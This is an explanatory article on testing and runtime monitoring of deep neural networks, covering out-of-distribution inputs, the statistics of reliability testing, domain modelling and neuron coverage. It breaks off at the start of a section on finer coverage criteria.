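# Runtime verification as a complement to testing for deep neural networks

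## What testing and runtime verification are

Runtime verification checks whether a system satisfies stated properties while it runs. Engineers developed it for conventional software, including flight software. A small extra program monitors the main program and raises an alarm when the main program breaks a rule. In testing, developers run the system before release on inputs they have chosen and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Deep neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition, speech transcription and text generation, are hard to test this way because they often do well on the test inputs and then fail in use. Some researchers have therefore proposed checking them at runtime as well.

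### Networks and the data they learn from

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write it as a chain of layers,

$$f = f^L \circ f^{L-1} \circ \dots \circ f^1,$$

where each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list. In the simplest design every entry of the new list comes from one neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and then applies a simple non-linear function, often $\max(0, x)$. "Deep" just means that there are many layers. In an image classifier the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The set of all inputs that anyone could give the network is its input space.

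A neural network that detects pedestrians in images learns to do so from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Each example pairs an input with its correct output (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. A network can match its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some of the data back. They usually split the data into three sets that share no examples: a training set, a validation set for comparing versions and choosing settings, and a test set for the final evaluation. The accuracy quoted for a network is usually its accuracy on the test set.

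Using that figure to estimate accuracy in use assumes that future inputs will come from the same sources and in the same proportions as the collected data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it meets in use. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites networks that outline polyps in medical images. These networks found polyps at a significantly lower rate when the medical centre or lighting changed, even though their developers had trained them with procedures meant to help them generalise.

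An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those the training data represent, and in-distribution otherwise. In an extreme case, Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The scores for the ten digits add up to 1, and for around 4,000 of the pictures one digit scored between 0.95 and 1, although no digit was correct. The networks didn't crash or show an error message, because a network returns an answer for any input of the right size.

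Cheng and colleagues admit that the field defines "out-of-distribution" ambiguously. Part of the trouble is that a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and get some familiar ones wrong. The set of inputs on which a given network performs acceptably is its model scope, and nobody can determine it from the training data. The operational design domain, by contrast, is the stated set of conditions under which the system should work, such as motorways in daylight. For complex autonomous systems this statement is often incomplete, and the collected data set is then the only record of what the developers intended.

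### Test cases, oracles and two kinds of criteria

A test case is an input together with a way of judging the output it produces. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) describe a typical test suite as a list of inputs with their expected outputs. They also describe a variant that lists only inputs, where a separate test oracle judges whether each output is right. An oracle for a sorting routine is easy to write because it only has to check that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers that went in. For a photograph, the oracle is usually a person who looks at it and labels it, and every label costs money.

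The phrase "test criteria" causes confusion because writers use it for two unrelated things. A coverage criterion measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system, for instance by the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Tests could execute every line of a sorting routine, and so achieve full line coverage, without anyone checking its output. A test criterion in the narrower sense is the rule a monitor uses to judge whether one execution, or a series of them, is acceptable. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use the term in this narrower sense. Such a rule can be weaker than an oracle, since it may mark an execution as suspect even when the correct output is unknown.

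### Checking a program while it runs

Leucker and Schallhart define runtime verification as the discipline concerned with techniques for checking whether a run of a system "satisfies or violates a given correctness property". The standard set-up adds instrumentation and a monitor to the system. Instrumentation extracts measurements from the running system and reports them as events, and the sequence of events from one run is a trace. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that instruments a small bank-account program by inserting a logging line into its deposit and withdrawal functions. The monitor reads the trace, compares it with a test criterion and gives a verdict. The verdict goes to a user or to supervising software, which may start a fallback. In the aircraft architecture that *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance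 of Autonomous UAS* describes, for example, a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one.

Monitoring can happen offline, on a stored log after the run, or online, during the run. Offline monitoring adds less overhead to the running system but finds violations too late to limit the damage. In online monitoring, the system may pause after each event until the monitor has processed it, which detects violations promptly but slows the system. Alternatively, the system and the monitor may run in parallel, in which case an alarm can lag behind the fault.

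Take a server under the rule "every request gets an answer within 2 seconds". In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about events and the time between them, the rule reads

$$\Box\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\ \text{answer}),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every point from now on" and $\Diamond_{[0,2]}$ means "at some point in the next 2 seconds". Suppose request A arrives at time zero and request B three seconds later.

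| Time (s) | Event in the trace | Request A | Request B | Rule for every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A arrives | not yet decided | | not yet decided |
| 1.4 | answer to A | satisfied | | not yet decided |
| 3.0 | B arrives | satisfied | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 4.5 | clock reading | satisfied | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 5.1 | clock reading, no answer to B | satisfied | violated | violated |
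| 5.6 | answer to B | satisfied | violated | violated |

The late answer at 5.6 seconds changes nothing, since no later event can undo a missed deadline. The trace also needs clock readings because a monitor runs only when an event arrives. A server that has stopped responding produces no events, so without clock readings the monitor could not raise the alarm until the next message.

The last column never shows "satisfied", and it never could while the server stays open to new requests. The reason lies in how a monitor with three verdicts works. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) sets out the definition compactly. For a property $\psi$ and a finite trace $\rho$,

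$$\mathrm{Mon}_\psi(\rho)=\begin{cases}\top & \text{if every continuation of } \rho \text{ satisfies } \psi,\\ \bot & \text{if every continuation of } \rho \text{ violates } \psi,\\ ? & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After 1.4 seconds, some but not all continuations of the trace contain a missed deadline, so the verdict on the whole rule is "?". Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only "true" and "false" would mislead here because it would have to report "true" for a rule that the next event might break. They also want a monitor to give its final verdict as soon as every continuation leads to the same verdict, which in the example is just after 5.0 seconds rather than at 5.6.

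Without a deadline, the rule becomes "every request eventually gets an answer". No finite trace can show that this rule is violated, because a missing answer might still come, or that it is satisfied, because another request might follow. Bartocci and colleagues use a similar rule to show that some properties are not worth monitoring. Practical tools avoid this problem by requiring time limits. *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020), a NASA report on a language for writing monitors, gives the example of a safety system that must engage within five steps after the program detects an excessive battery voltage.

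### Where the field came from

People monitored programs long before the practice was called runtime verification. The community that uses that name grew out of a workshop first held in 2001, which became a yearly conference in 2010. The field's methods come largely from model checking, a branch of formal verification, which is why so many of its rules are written in temporal logic.

Runtime verification attracted early interest in aviation. In September 2008 NASA gave the software firm Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace a contract to study monitors for avionics with hard time limits. A survey at the start of the project found that most existing tools did not suit avionics. The team wanted monitors that would not change the behavior or timing of the aircraft's software or require it to be recertified, and it built Copilot to produce them. Copilot turns a short list of rules into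 C code that uses a fixed amount of time and memory. Galois reports that the project used monitors in flight tests on a NASA drone to detect failures of pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. According to a January 2025 release note on the Copilot project's page, a NASA Langley branch uses the language to monitor test flights of drones. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues place Copilot aboard space shuttles, which does not match these accounts. In 2020 Perez and colleagues called Copilot a research effort with no plans to take it through the US aviation regulator's qualification process, so its use in these flights does not imply regulatory approval.

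### Proof before use

Static formal verification aims to prove, before anyone uses the system, that the output $f(x)$ has property $P$ for every input $x$ in a set $X$. Model checking does this for programs by examining every execution that a model of the program allows. Runtime verification checks only whether the current execution is permitted, which is far easier. When the model is a nondeterministic finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states, a computer can check one execution with very little memory, but nobody knows an efficient general method for checking all of them.

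Perez and colleagues write that runtime verification is "not a proof of correctness", but they consider it a significant improvement over testing alone. One advantage it has over proof is that it examines the real system. A proof normally concerns a model of the software, and if the model is inaccurate, the proven property may fail in the software itself.

Perez and colleagues also wrote that systems built with machine learning are not amenable to formal verification. That seems too sweeping, as Cheng and colleagues list formal verification among the techniques engineers use on networks in safety-critical work. A proof needs a property that someone can write as a formula. One such property is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than one per cent, although a proof of it for one photograph covers only versions of that photograph with changes that small. Nobody has a formula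 for whether a picture shows a pedestrian, so engineers cannot prove that a network outputs "pedestrian" exactly when the picture shows one.

### From programs to networks

Monitors for neural networks lack the same formula. The server's monitor can check whether the server met its deadline by reading the clock and the messages. A car's pedestrian detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, or get an object's class or size wrong, but a monitor cannot check for these errors directly because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the true state of the street is not available for comparison while the car drives. A network's monitor therefore has to use a surrogate, a quantity that stands in for a property such as correctness and can be computed without the right answer. A common choice is how unfamiliar the input looks. The verdict is then usually just "acceptable" or "alarm", and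 it can be wrong.

Suppose the event a monitor should detect is a wrong output, and it raises an alarm for 80 of 100 wrong outputs and stays silent for 900 of 1,000 right ones. Its true positive rate, the share of events it classifies correctly, is 80 per cent. Its true negative rate, the share of non-events it classifies correctly, is 90 per cent. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 85 per cent, but 100 of its 180 alarms are false.

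Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that developers cannot assemble tests that represent what a deep network will encounter in use. They argue that runtime verification avoids this problem because the test cases come from the running system. They concede that someone must still design the test criteria, which they call the main obstacle, and that runtime verification may therefore be less robust than conventional testing.

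## Why a test suite cannot cover a very large input space

Spelled out, the argument of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues against relying on tests before release has three premises:

1. A network's input space is too large for anyone to test every input.
2. Testers cannot get round this by sorting inputs into classes and testing a few from each.
3. Testers cannot draw a sample that represents the inputs the network will meet in use.

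If all three premises are true, good test results are weak evidence that a network will perform well in use. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues only imply the premise about classes when they write that conventional software generally has a well-defined input space from which testers can draw cases.

### Counting the inputs

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels has one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images is

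$$256^{784} = 10^{784\,\log_{10}256} \approx 10^{1888}.$$

A computer that tested a trillion images a second would test about $3 \times 10^{28}$ in a billion years. The same calculation works for a colour photograph, which has three values per pixel, and for a text prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table uses a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Input | Number of values | Options for each value | Possible inputs |
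|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 | 784 | 256 | about $10^{1{,}888}$ |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 | $10^{5{,}000}$ |
| Colour photograph, 1200 × 1200 | 4,320,000 | 256 | about $10^{10{,}400{,}000}$ |

Most of these images would look like random noise, and no camera would take them. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) therefore cites a separate estimate of how many images of this size a camera could capture. The estimate's "very conservative" lower bound is $10^{400}$, which is still far too many to test exhaustively.

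The input space is very large, but its size alone proves little. A sorting routine that accepts a list of 1,000 numbers, each 32 bits long, has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{9633}$, far more than there are for the small greyscale image. Programmers still test sorting routines with a few dozen lists and trust the result.

### Dividing the inputs into classes

Programmers can test a conventional program with a few inputs because they don't treat every input as a separate case. Suppose a ticket machine charges half price below age 16, full price from 16 to 64 and a reduced price from 65. In equivalence partitioning, the tester picks one age from each class, such as 10, 40 and 80, because the program handles all ages in a class with the same instructions. Boundary-value testing adds 15, 16, 64 and 65, since programmers often write "greater than" where they meant "at least".

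Combinatorial testing varies several settings at once. Four settings with three options each allow 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of options from different settings. A tester who runs only those nine assumes that faults come from one option or from two together, not from a particular combination of three or four.

These techniques depend on inputs in the same class behaving alike. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, calls this the uniformity hypothesis, meaning that any two test cases from a class are equally suitable for detecting a given error. For the ticket machine, a tester can confirm the hypothesis by finding the line of code that compares the age with 16.

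No line of a network's code separates cats from dogs. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, by Pei, Wang and colleagues, points out that any single input can execute all the program statements a network uses, and that the distinction between a cat and a dog is in the weights. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$ works a little like a branch, because it outputs either zero or its weighted sum. But 1,000 such neurons allow up to $2^{1000}$ patterns of zero and non-zero outputs, about $10^{301}$, and there is no reason to expect any of them to match a class such as "pedestrian in rain".

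Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, show how badly the uniformity hypothesis can fail. Wiesbrock's example is an altered picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. Any sensible tester would put the original and altered pictures in the same equivalence class. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang et al., 2018) describes the general case as two apparently indistinguishable inputs that lead to contradictory decisions.

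The cause is partly simple arithmetic. Take a neuron that computes the weighted sum $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ over the pixels $x_i$. Now change every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. The sum rises by

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Each change to a pixel is too small to see, but all the changes push the sum in the same direction, so the total grows with the number of pixels. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) cites research showing that this linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to produce adversarial examples. It also reports that inserting misleading sentences into the passages of a reading-comprehension test lowered the score from 75 to 36 per cent.

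Even very small classes contain too many inputs to test individually. If each pixel of one MNIST digit can stay as it is or change by a single brightness level, the class has between $2^{784}$ and $3^{784}$ members, or about $10^{236}$ to $10^{374}$. The exact number depends on how many pixels are already pure black or pure white, since those can change in only one direction. Pei and colleagues give the lower figure.

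For some small classes of inputs, though, engineers can establish that the network behaves uniformly. One tool from Pei and colleagues, VeriVis, checks all rotations of an image by up to five degrees. The angle can take infinitely many values, but pixel values and positions are whole numbers, so the rotations produce only finitely many pictures and the tool can try them all. Another, ReluVal, calculates bounds on the outputs for a range of inputs without trying them one by one. Each result applies only to the image or range the engineer started from. Pei and colleagues expect that guarantees for individual inputs "should hopefully also generalize", on the assumption that the data set is representative, which Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues dispute.

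Deep neural networks fail on ordinary inputs as well as on adversarial examples. Someone usually has to construct an adversarial example, since natural disturbances such as rain on a lens don't follow the signs of a network's weights. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite medical networks that failed on ordinary images of kinds that had been scarce in the data. Skin-cancer networks failed on some skin tones, and networks that detect a diabetic eye disease failed on images from some equipment. A tester who sorted the skin images by diagnosis would have put light and dark skin in the same class. To choose the right classes, testers must guess beforehand which attributes will affect the network's performance.

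Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues go too far when they write that fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, is not generally feasible for networks. Marijan and Gotlieb describe two fuzzing tools for networks, one of which outperformed random testing. Pei and colleagues report that their own tools found thousands of errors, some of them by adding fog or rain to road scenes and checking that the steering angle hardly changed. Tests like these don't need a new label for every altered image. However, while a tool that searches for errors can prove that they exist, the number it finds depends on how extensively it searches and doesn't indicate how often the network will be wrong in use.

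### Testing a random sample

Random sampling can estimate how often something happens without covering every possible input. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has almost the same precision in a country of five million as in one of 300 million. By the same logic, having $10^{1888}$ possible images should not prevent such an estimate.

Let $p$ be the probability that a network gets a randomly drawn input wrong. If the draws are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the testers do see none. They can then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

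$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and people who monitor the safety of medicines use it routinely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3 divided by the number of patients. The formula does not depend on the size of the input space.

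A clean result is the cheapest case. If the network makes an error or two during the test, the numerator rises and the testers need more inputs to support the same claim:

| Errors seen in $n$ tests | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Labelled inputs to show $p \le 10^{-4}$ | Labelled inputs to show $p \le 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
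| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

Even a network that is good enough will often fail to get through without an error. If its true error rate is half the permitted $10^{-4}$, it makes 1.5 errors on average in 30,000 tests, and its chance of making none is only $e^{-1.5}$, or 22 per cent. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula that takes this risk into account. For small error rates it simplifies to

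$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\sqrt{p} + b\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0-p}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_0$ is the permitted error rate and $p$ is the rate the developers expect. Both $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The value of $a$ depends on the tolerated chance of rejecting a good network, and $b$ on the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one. Both equal 1.645 when each chance is 5 per cent. If $p$ is half of $p_0$, the formula gives about 315,000 labelled inputs for $p_0 = 10^{-4}$ and about 32 million for $p_0 = 10^{-6}$.

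Whether a test set this large is practical depends on how quickly and accurately people can label it. If a person needs ten seconds per image, 30,000 labels take about 83 hours, which is manageable, but three million take more than 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Annotators who mislabel one image in a thousand will also put 3,000 wrong labels into a set of three million, while a network with an error rate of $10^{-6}$ would make about three errors on it. Rechecking every image where the network and the label disagree would correct most of the wrong labels, but it would miss images that both got wrong in the same way.

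The count also applies only to one fixed network. If developers retrain it after an error, the new weights make it a different network, and they need fresh test inputs because the old ones influenced the retraining.

### The argument about ultra-reliable software

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, used the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Programs don't wear out, but they can still be given a failure probability because they receive an unpredictable sequence of inputs from their surroundings, so their fixed faults cause errors at unpredictable times. This reasoning applies equally well to a trained network.

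If a system handles $K$ inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

Butler and Finelli considered a system that handles ten inputs a second and must meet a requirement typical of aviation, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. The permitted failure rate per input is then $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. A single copy of a system that just meets the requirement would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is very weak evidence for a failure rate.

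Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 between the first and the sixth repair. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Developers cannot count repairs this way with a neural network, because there is no faulty line to correct.

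Hardware engineers can also shorten a test by increasing heat, load or some other stress until the product fails, then calculating its reliability under normal conditions. Goldman and Tsotsos object that this works only when engineers understand precisely why the product fails, and nobody understands a vision network's failures that well.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. Many networks are slow in this sense. A hospital produces a scan every few minutes at most, and a computer can run a network on thousands of stored scans in that time. But the tenth of a second has to include the time to judge the answer. Butler and Finelli warned that judging answers often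 makes a test slower than normal operation, and a radiologist has to judge the answers for scans.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited a similar argument that they had made around the same time as Butler and Finelli. They found that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt now concerned the test oracle and the test harness, the software that feeds in the tests and records the results. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, although other writers often credit them with one of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

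How much this matters for a network depends on its target failure rate. Goldman and Tsotsos cite targets such as $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for key aircraft components. They contrast these with an error rate of about 1 per cent for the best image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's top five guesses. The comparison is rough, as they partly admit. A detector can get one frame wrong without the car crashing, because another frame follows almost at once and other parts of the car may catch the error. Butler and Finelli's argument rules out using tests to show that a network meets a target of $10^{-9}$, but not a target of $10^{-4}$, for which 30,000 random, correctly labelled inputs would be good evidence.

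According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest safety level, even though it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### When the sample is not random

The larger problem is that developers can easily break three necessary conditions without noticing: the tests must be independent, the error rate must stay constant, and the inputs must be a random draw from those the network will receive.

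The rule of three assumes that test inputs are independent, and inputs that are near copies of each other are not. A car camera that records ten frames a second collects 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If those frames all come from one sunny drive, they are evidence about that drive only, and the rule of three would give a far too optimistic bound on the failure rate.

The error rate changes when the mix of inputs changes, even if the network does not. Suppose a detector is wrong on one daytime image in 100,000 and on one night image in 1,000. In a test set with 1 per cent night images, its error rate is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. In a winter month when 40 per cent of the driving is at night, its error rate is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, 20 times higher. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability and noted that the analysis is even harder without this assumption, because testers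 must estimate the failure rate separately for each point in time.

Goldman and Tsotsos examine the condition of random selection most closely. People who build image data sets usually list some classes, often decide how many images they want of each, and then collect them with search engines or cameras. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. It gives reliable results only under conditions that are hard to check, including nearly random selection within each quota and a trustworthy outside source for the size of each group. A set collected from the internet does not meet the random selection condition, because a picture that nobody has uploaded cannot be selected.

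To express the resulting error, they use a formula from survey statistics. Let $N$ be the number of images in the whole population and $n$ the number in the test set. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the network's results, which is at most ¼ when each answer is simply right or wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the network's getting it right. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is then

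$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2.$$

In a simple random sample, $\rho$ is zero on average and $\rho^2$ averages $1/(N-1)$. The population size then cancels almost completely, which is why pollsters can ignore it. When the collection method favours easy images, $\rho^2$ is larger and the population size no longer cancels. In an example from Goldman and Tsotsos, $\rho$ is about 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, which would be $5 \times 10^{19}$ images for a population of $10^{20}$. The measured accuracy could still be off by around 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images.

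Goldman and Tsotsos conclude from this that testers need at least half the population to be confident of getting within 5 points of the true accuracy. In general that does not follow, because $\rho$ cannot stay at 0.1 when the test set is a minute fraction of the population. By a bound that they quote, $\rho^2$ averages at most $n/(N-n)$, which is about $10^{-14}$ for a million images out of $10^{20}$. The error may therefore be small in a particular case, but their calculation does establish that nobody can tell whether it is. If $\rho^2$ is as large as the bound allows, $n$ drops out of the formula and the error is as large as $\sigma$ however many images the testers add. The testers also cannot estimate $\rho$ from the test set alone, because that requires knowing the true accuracy or how the collection method relates to difficulty.

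A larger dataset gathered in the same way has the same bias. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten. For image classifiers, they cite the drops in accuracy that researchers have measured on newly collected test sets.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception to their paper's subtitle, which says that readers "will never have enough images". A hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, that collection serves as a random sample for this hospital, and the rule of three applies. Extending the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar. The premise about sampling can therefore fail in a narrow, stable setting, though it holds in an open one such as city traffic. Goldman and Tsotsos also limit their argument to uses that require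 showing that the failure rate is below a specific threshold.

### Is representative sampling as hard as perfect generalisation?

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues make a much stronger claim about sampling. They write that real inputs lie on a manifold, which can be pictured as a thin, curved sheet inside the enormous space of possible pixel values. They argue that sampling the variety a network will meet in use would require an accurate model of this sheet, and that building one is "a task of equal difficulty to training a network capable of perfect generalization". They cite two earlier works for this, one an empirical study of how companies test machine learning, but offer no proof.

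Proving that sampling representative test cases is equivalent to generalising would require showing that a solution to either task yields a solution to the other. In general this fails in both directions. In one counterexample, a network receives the product of two large random primes and must output the last digit of the smaller prime. Anyone can produce representative test cases with correct labels by choosing the primes first, but generalisation is extremely hard because nobody knows a fast way to find the label from the product alone. In another, a network must decide whether a photograph's average brightness is above some value. A few lines of code do this perfectly, but that code does not help assemble a representative set of street photographs.

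Sampling from the manifold doesn't require a model of it. For example, a camera that saves frames at random moments collects a representative sample of the scenes in its view, without anyone having to specify what streets look like.

A weaker claim does seem right. Developers who test before release need samples of conditions that have not happened yet, such as next winter's roads or images from the scanner a hospital will buy in two years. They have to predict these conditions, and they may omit the very ones that make the network fail. This is enough to support the premise about sampling in an open setting, without relying on any claim about perfect generalisation.

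### Modelling the conditions of use

Wiesbrock published a testing-based answer to this problem in September 2026. If testers cannot draw a random sample from the operational design domain, he suggests that they write down a probability model of the domain and sample from the model.

He starts with a network that tells dogs from cats and is right on 85 per cent of dogs and 95 per cent of cats. One tester uses 100 dogs and 900 cats and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German dog or cat is

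$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%.$$

Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results. In Wiesbrock's view, combinatorial testing has the same flaw, because it picks combinations without regard to how often they occur.

For a real system, the model begins with an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things that can appear in the domain and their possible properties. Wiesbrock's main example is a driverless train. The catalogue describes a stretch of track as a list of parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. It also includes signals, weather, roads, vehicles and so on. Every combination of classes is an abstract test case. Each one gets a probability, and Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. Testers draw abstract cases according to these probabilities and turn each into a concrete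 one, for instance by picking an exact curve radius from its class.

Engineers cannot write down a probability for every combination, because ten properties with four options each already have over a million combinations. Wiesbrock asks them only for the frequency of each option by itself and for simple functions that describe how properties depend on each other, such as fewer pedestrians when it rains. For ten such properties, the frequencies require 30 independent numbers. Algorithms then calculate a full set of probabilities consistent with the frequencies and functions.

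With a model of the domain, testers can claim that, if the model is right, the error rate is below $10^{-4}$, and a customer or an auditor can read the model and dispute it. Testers can also reuse old test results by giving more weight to classes that are under-represented in the test set, but reweighting changes the statistical significance of the result and cannot help a class with no test images.

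Averages over a whole domain can hide a serious failure. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a system that may miss at most one in $10^8$ people on the tracks. Suppose it misses people with light skin at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and people with dark skin at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$ and the system passes. He argues that the limit must hold for each group separately. By the rule of three, this would take 300 million error-free tests per group, so a probability model does not reduce the number of tests that Butler and Finelli's arithmetic requires.

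Goldman and Tsotsos had considered weighting two years earlier and were pessimistic about it. Weighting can correct the proportions between classes but not a biased choice of images within a class, so it works well only if the network's accuracy is nearly the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock requires practically the same thing when he tells engineers to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. He admits that "with realistic capacities" engineers can hardly do this systematically, because, as the panda and skin-tone examples show, a network's accuracy may depend on attributes that an engineer would not list.

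He answers that any approximation of the population is better than none, and reports that in his group's earlier experiments even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. But a wrong approximation can be worse than none. A test with equal numbers of dogs and cats gives 90 per cent, close to the correct 90.7. A tester who wrongly believed that Germany had three dogs for every cat would adjust that figure to 87.5.

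The other dispute is about where the proportions come from. Goldman and Tsotsos say that weighting needs something like a census, and that no census of images exists. Wiesbrock would instead use official statistics, expert knowledge and records. This approach is plausible for a railway, where an operator knows its lines and signals, but much less plausible for a network that accepts any photograph or text.

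Labels are still expensive, and Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulated test cases. A simulator supplies the correct answer automatically because it placed the person on the track. But the images have to be realistic enough for the network, and Marijan and Gotlieb report that the artificially altered road images from one well-known tool were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems. Engineers can check the model's frequencies against records from the line, as Wiesbrock suggests, and correct any errors. An obstacle that nobody thought to include in the catalogue has no frequency to check and will not appear in any test drawn from the model.

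## Neuron coverage as a measure of test thoroughness

Wiesbrock chooses tests by modelling the world outside the network. Since 2017, other researchers have tried to judge a set of tests by what happens inside the network when it runs them.

Neuron coverage is based on line coverage, also called statement coverage. Line coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it skips. If the tests for a payroll program execute only 60 per cent of its statements, the programmer can see which statements no test has run. Statement coverage does not provide this information for a neural network, because a single input can execute all of the network's code and bring coverage to 100 per cent.

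### From statements to neurons

In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in a testing tool called DeepXplore. They count neurons where a programmer would count statements. The number that a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation, and a set of tests covers a neuron if at least one test raises its activation above a chosen threshold. Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests, $a_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ the threshold. Then

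$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ a_n(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

DeepXplore searches for inputs that increase neuron coverage and cause several networks built for the same task to disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the inputs do not need labels.

Tests can activate every neuron in a network and still miss its errors. For example, a network that takes a single number $x$ as input could have two hidden neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and output 1 if their sum, which equals $|x|$, exceeds 5.5 and 0 otherwise. If the correct output is 1 when $|x|$ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, the network is wrong when $5 < |x| \le 5.5$. The test $x=1$ activates one neuron and $x=-1$ activates the other, which gives 100 per cent neuron coverage. The network correctly outputs 0 for both, so neither test reveals an error.

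Full statement coverage can also miss errors, such as a "greater than" that should have been "at least", but it guarantees that the tests ran every line, including any faulty ones. Full neuron coverage gives no comparable guarantee, because a network's mistakes are not usually confined to one neuron that the tests might fail to activate. In the example, the fault is the number 5.5, which every possible test uses.

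Neuron coverage may also repeat the problem it was meant to solve. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) remark that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that a network behaves differently on different inputs because its neurons output different values.

### Finer criteria

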